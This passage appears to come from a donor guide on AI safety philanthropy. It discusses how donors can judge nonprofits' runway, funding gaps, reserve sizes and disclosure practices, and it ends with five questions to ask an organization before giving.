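The reviewer considered these results only suggestive. One university center's grants ended at various dates between early 2022 and mid-2024, so a single runway figure meant little. The reviewer also concluded that many of the groups doing the best research were poor choices for donors that year, because they either were already well funded or disclosed too little to be evaluated.

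Manifund's regrantors, who each get a budget to give away at their own discretion, ask applicants similar questions directly. Ryan Kidd, co-director of the research training program MATS, asked one applicant how much funding it had, how long its runway was and where else it had applied that year. The last question helps a regrantor guess whether someone else would pay. Kidd gave PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other fields into AI safety, $25,000, the minimum its project needed. He thought his money would make less difference there because PIBBSS had a large budget and a good track record, but he said he might give much more if its fundraising failed. He fully funded a weekend course in Australia, partly because it was cheap and partly because he thought he knew the local talent better than other funders did.

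In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) sorted organizations by how much more funding they could use. "Low" meant less than about $250,000 could fully fund the organization, "medium" meant $250,000 to $2 million, and "high" meant it could probably make good use of more than $2 million. Mowshowitz, who has helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose its grants, rated his confidence in each organization separately. He gave the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, his highest confidence rating but listed its funding needed as "None Right Now."

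These bands go out of date quickly, as Mowshowitz warned. He did not have time to update the guide for the 2026 giving season, so anyone who used it in December 2026 was relying on figures at least a year old.

### Stated gaps and room for more funding

Room for more funding is how much more money an organization could use well, and a stated gap is at best an estimate of it. In *Giving Tuesday*, Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced an appeal from his own nonprofit, Balsa Research, which works on US shipping law and typically receives only about $100,000 a year. Balsa wanted $250,000 to continue mostly as it was and hire an editor, or $650,000 to grow as fast as it thought realistic over 12 months. The extra money would pay for two analysts at about $150,000 each and a part-time legislative drafter at about $80,000, which brings the total to about $630,000. The larger request is therefore both a funding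 gap and Balsa's estimate of how much it could use in a year.

An outside supporter may think an organization could use far more money than it requests. Lightcone Infrastructure sought about $2 million in its 2025 appeal, but Mowshowitz put its yearly costs at about $3 million and thought it could make excellent use of more than ten times that. Lightcone could pay off its mortgage, buy neighboring buildings and eventually fund new sites. The larger plans would also depend on finding the right people to run them. Mowshowitz disclosed close ties to Lightcone.

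Room for more funding can also be smaller than the funding gap. Part of MIRI's $6 million gap was meant to maintain two years of reserves, and that part would have paid for little extra work in 2026. An organization that wants money for five researchers may find only two worth hiring. Mowshowitz noticed that nearly every group seemed eager to double its staff, and he put organizations in the top band only if he was confident they could use the money.

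### What does an unfilled gap signal?

If a promising organization is short of money, a donor may wonder what the large funders know that the donor doesn't. Mowshowitz calls this adverse selection. Funders have probably already funded the most obviously good opportunities, so the ones still open to the public are worse on average. He thinks small donors do best where they have local knowledge, especially if they can tell that a project was passed over only because others hadn't heard of it.

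A shortage of grantmakers may explain many funding gaps, but it can't explain all of them. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this work, and that together they direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year. At $300 million a year, each would be responsible for $5 million to $10 million, which leaves little time for a group that wants $80,000. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy before it became Coefficient Giving, said that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its technical safety funding. But he added that when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent ones that were ready to fund.

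A gap can also stay open because each funder expects another to fill it. Kidd liked the Center for AI Safety but planned to look first for projects where his grants were less likely to replace larger funders' money. This makes sense for one donor, but a popular organization can end up short of money if every donor does it.

Forethought's case shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell why a funding gap exists. Someone asked why Coefficient Giving was recommending Forethought to other donors but had not filled the gap with money from Good Ventures. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, provides most of Coefficient Giving's funding. Forethought replied that Coefficient Giving was still keen to recommend it, but had recently confirmed that Forethought did not fit Good Ventures' "specific preferences at the moment". Forethought could not say why.

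Coefficient Giving, which evaluated Forethought, and Good Ventures, whose money it usually spends, came to different decisions. The refusal is weak evidence against Forethought's quality, since Coefficient Giving still recommended it. But "preferences" could cover a choice of topics, concern about reputation or doubts about the value of the research, so the refusal may reflect both limits on what the funder supports and a judgment of quality. The recommendation is also weaker evidence than a grant, because Coefficient Giving risked much less by making it, although bad advice could damage its standing with the donors it advises. The person who asked was satisfied, and said they generally trusted Coefficient Giving's judgment more than Good Ventures'.

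### Should donors favor the group closest to closing?

Many donors want to give where their money decides whether a project survives. Mowshowitz objects to donors who always insist on being a "funder of last resort". He argues that if they give only when key projects are in danger, organizations gain by putting their best work at risk, and those that run lean or protect their core work lose out.

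Two invented groups, Oak and Elm, do equally good work and each spend $1 million a year. Oak has 18 months of runway and Elm has three. A donor has $250,000, enough for three months of work at either group. Suppose there is a 40% chance that nobody else will pay for those three months at Elm, and a 10% chance at Oak, which has much longer to find the money. On average, the gift adds 1.2 months of work at Elm and 0.3 at Oak. The difference is probably larger in practice, because a group that closes loses its staff and is expensive to restart.

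The case for giving a single gift to Elm is therefore strong. But if every donor reasons this way every year, Oak will learn that saving money reduces the gifts it receives. It will then have good reason to spend down to three months too, and donors will face two emergencies a year with no extra money to deal with them.

How much this matters depends on who is giving. Someone who gives $500 once has almost no effect on how Oak plans its finances, so they can reasonably choose Elm. A fund that pays for a third of Oak's budget has a large effect, as does a published guide that thousands of small donors follow. Large funders and guide writers could judge each group by the value of its next year of work and ignore its reserves unless they exceed some ceiling, such as 24 months. Oak would then lose nothing by saving up to that ceiling. They could still help Elm, but should first ask why it has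 only three months left. If a funder suddenly collapsed, Elm was unlucky, but if Elm hired eight people without knowing how it would pay them in the spring, there is reason for caution.

### How large should reserves be?

General nonprofit standards leave a wide range. Nonprofit advisers commonly suggest a minimum of three to six months of expenses. The BBB Wise Giving Alliance, which monitors US charities, has long held that a charity's available unrestricted net assets should not exceed three times the higher of its past year's expenses and its current budget. Using the higher figure helps fast-growing groups. Redwood Research, for example, was over the limit at the end of 2021 based on its past spending, but well under it based on what it spent in 2022. MIRI had about $26 million after its gifts of early 2026, slightly more than three times its $8 million median budget, but would have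 fallen below that level within about three months.

Neither standard specifies where in that range an AI safety group should be. The yearly reviewer was skeptical of charities that said they needed money because they wanted much more than about 18 months of runway. The reviewer argued that a charity with a year's spending already in the bank has that money, plus whatever it raises that December, to last until the next fundraiser.

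The main practical argument for larger reserves is that they let people work and plan. An organization can offer a researcher a two-year job only if it is fairly sure it can pay for it. Mowshowitz adds that people who must regularly justify their existence to funders start choosing work that is easy to explain, and that this seriously damages their productivity. He therefore advises donors not to worry too much about giving an organization slightly more than it needs. Anonymous donors who ask for very little in return fund him to write full time, so he has seen the benefits himself but also has a financial interest in the practice.

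Reserves also give an organization time to replace a lost funder. If each application takes six months, an organization that wants time for two applications and three months to wind down properly needs 15 months of reserves when it starts the first. An organization with many small donors can manage with less, because it is unlikely to lose them all at once.

Having several funders protects an organization less if they all depend on the same industry. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter got an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, have much of their wealth tied up in AI. Both were early investors in Anthropic.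 Employees of AI companies are another growing source of donations. Stan reported in September 2026 that the next wave of funding, about $40 billion a year, depended on two stock market listings. Anthropic had gone public by late November.

Suppose an organization spends $2 million a year and gets 70% of it from such donors. If they cut their giving by 80%, it would lose $1.12 million a year. Six months of reserves would let it keep working at full size for about 11 months, and 24 months of reserves would let it do so for more than three and a half years. This works only if the reserves are in cash or something similarly safe, since technology shares would probably fall along with the donations. Another of Chen's commenters thought the loss might matter less than it seems, because AI safety funding would be worth much less if AI progress had stalled.

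One argument against large reserves is that other groups could use the money now. A second year of runway for one group could pay for a year of work at another that has no money, and if dangerous AI may arrive soon, work done in 2029 may come too late. Gates (2026) argues in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that the chance to slow AI down is probably short-lived and that grassroots groups need money within weeks instead of months. Gates also believes that underfunded groups develop a "scarcity mindset" and hold back when they could be ambitious. On this view, donors should give quickly, partly so that groups feel secure enough to spend the money.

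Large reserves also weaken accountability. A group with enough money for five years can ignore its donors' doubts for most of that time. The yearly reviewer worried that such groups might "go rogue".

Donors could avoid both problems by holding the money themselves and giving it to whichever organizations turn out to need it. If ten organizations each spend $1 million a year and want an extra year of reserves, they need $10 million in total. But if only two of them are likely to lose their funding in any one year, a donor with $2 million can protect them all. The donor would have to make a firm promise, however, because an organization can't offer someone a job based on a donor's unspoken intention to help. A crash in AI valuations could also cut funding for all ten organizations at once and shrink the donor's $2 million.

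Reserves of 12 to 24 months of planned spending seem reasonable for most AI safety groups that depend on a few large funders. Closer to 24 months suits groups whose funders are all exposed to AI valuations, and closer to 12 suits groups whose work would lose most of its value if delayed by two years.

### How much should organizations disclose?

When MIRI appealed for money in December 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum commenter who asked for its past budgets also wanted a concrete list of what it had produced. The commenter accepted that some research might be an infohazard (information that could do harm if it spread, such as a discovery that helps companies build dangerous AI faster). But the commenter argued that MIRI could still say what type of project it was, how many hours it took and whether it was still running.

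A MIRI employee, not speaking for the whole organization, replied that people overestimated the role of secrecy. MIRI had kept research private for fear of speeding up AI, but that was not why it didn't publish complete lists of outputs and budgets. It mainly wanted to be free to try unusual projects without justifying each one exhaustively. The employee thought that donors who wanted to buy a specific, known product should give less of their money to MIRI.

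The commenter was not convinced, because other organizations also change projects often and still have to tell funders what worked. The employee then named MIRI's research on the theory of agents and its 2025 book as clear successes, and said that a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. This answer was useful to donors and revealed nothing dangerous, so MIRI could presumably include something like it in future appeals. The infohazard defense is weakest for total spending, which US nonprofits have to report on Form 990 anyway.

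The case for secrecy is much stronger for the research itself. Donors who pay for secret work may be supporting people who do nothing, but donors who refuse to pay for it give researchers a reason to publish things they shouldn't. A group can sometimes avoid this problem by showing its work privately to an evaluator whom donors trust. The yearly reviewer gave to one grantmaking fund in 2021 despite its weak public disclosure, because it had shared enough in private.

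Publishing more doesn't help much if nobody checks it. The groups Gates listed in November 2026 wrote most of their own summaries, and Gates warned readers that nobody had independently verified the claims. Standard questions from a third party can at least make it harder for groups to leave things out. Michael Dickens, who gives to AI safety advocacy groups, donated to PauseAI through Manifund partly because applications there often contained useful information missing from the groups' own websites.

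Disclosing a short runway can also harm the organization. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, disclosed that PauseAI had money only until October. A commenter thanked PauseAI for its openness, then asked what it was telling the volunteers who ran its local chapters and might soon lose the central staff they relied on. Paid staff who read such an appeal may start looking for other jobs, which makes the organization harder to rescue. Disclosure can also weaken the organization in negotiations, because a buyer who knows that a seller has less than a month of cash, as Lightcone did, can wait for a lower price.

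These drawbacks are greatest when runway is already very short, which is when donors most need to know about it. If an organization publishes its reserves and planned spending every year, including good years, people won't read its first disclosure as an alarm. It can still keep the names of possible donors and the details of negotiations private.

### What to ask before giving

A donor can learn most of what matters from a short email with five questions:

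1. How much unrestricted money do you have today, and how long will it last at the rate you plan to spend?
2. What have you received or been promised since you published your appeal? (Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants compiled from public sources, is a useful check, but private gifts may not appear in it.)
3. What would you do with the next $10,000, or whatever amount the donor has in mind, that you wouldn't do otherwise?
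4. Which funders have you applied to, and what reasons did they give if they said no?
5. If you raise nothing more, what will you cut first, and when will you have to decide?
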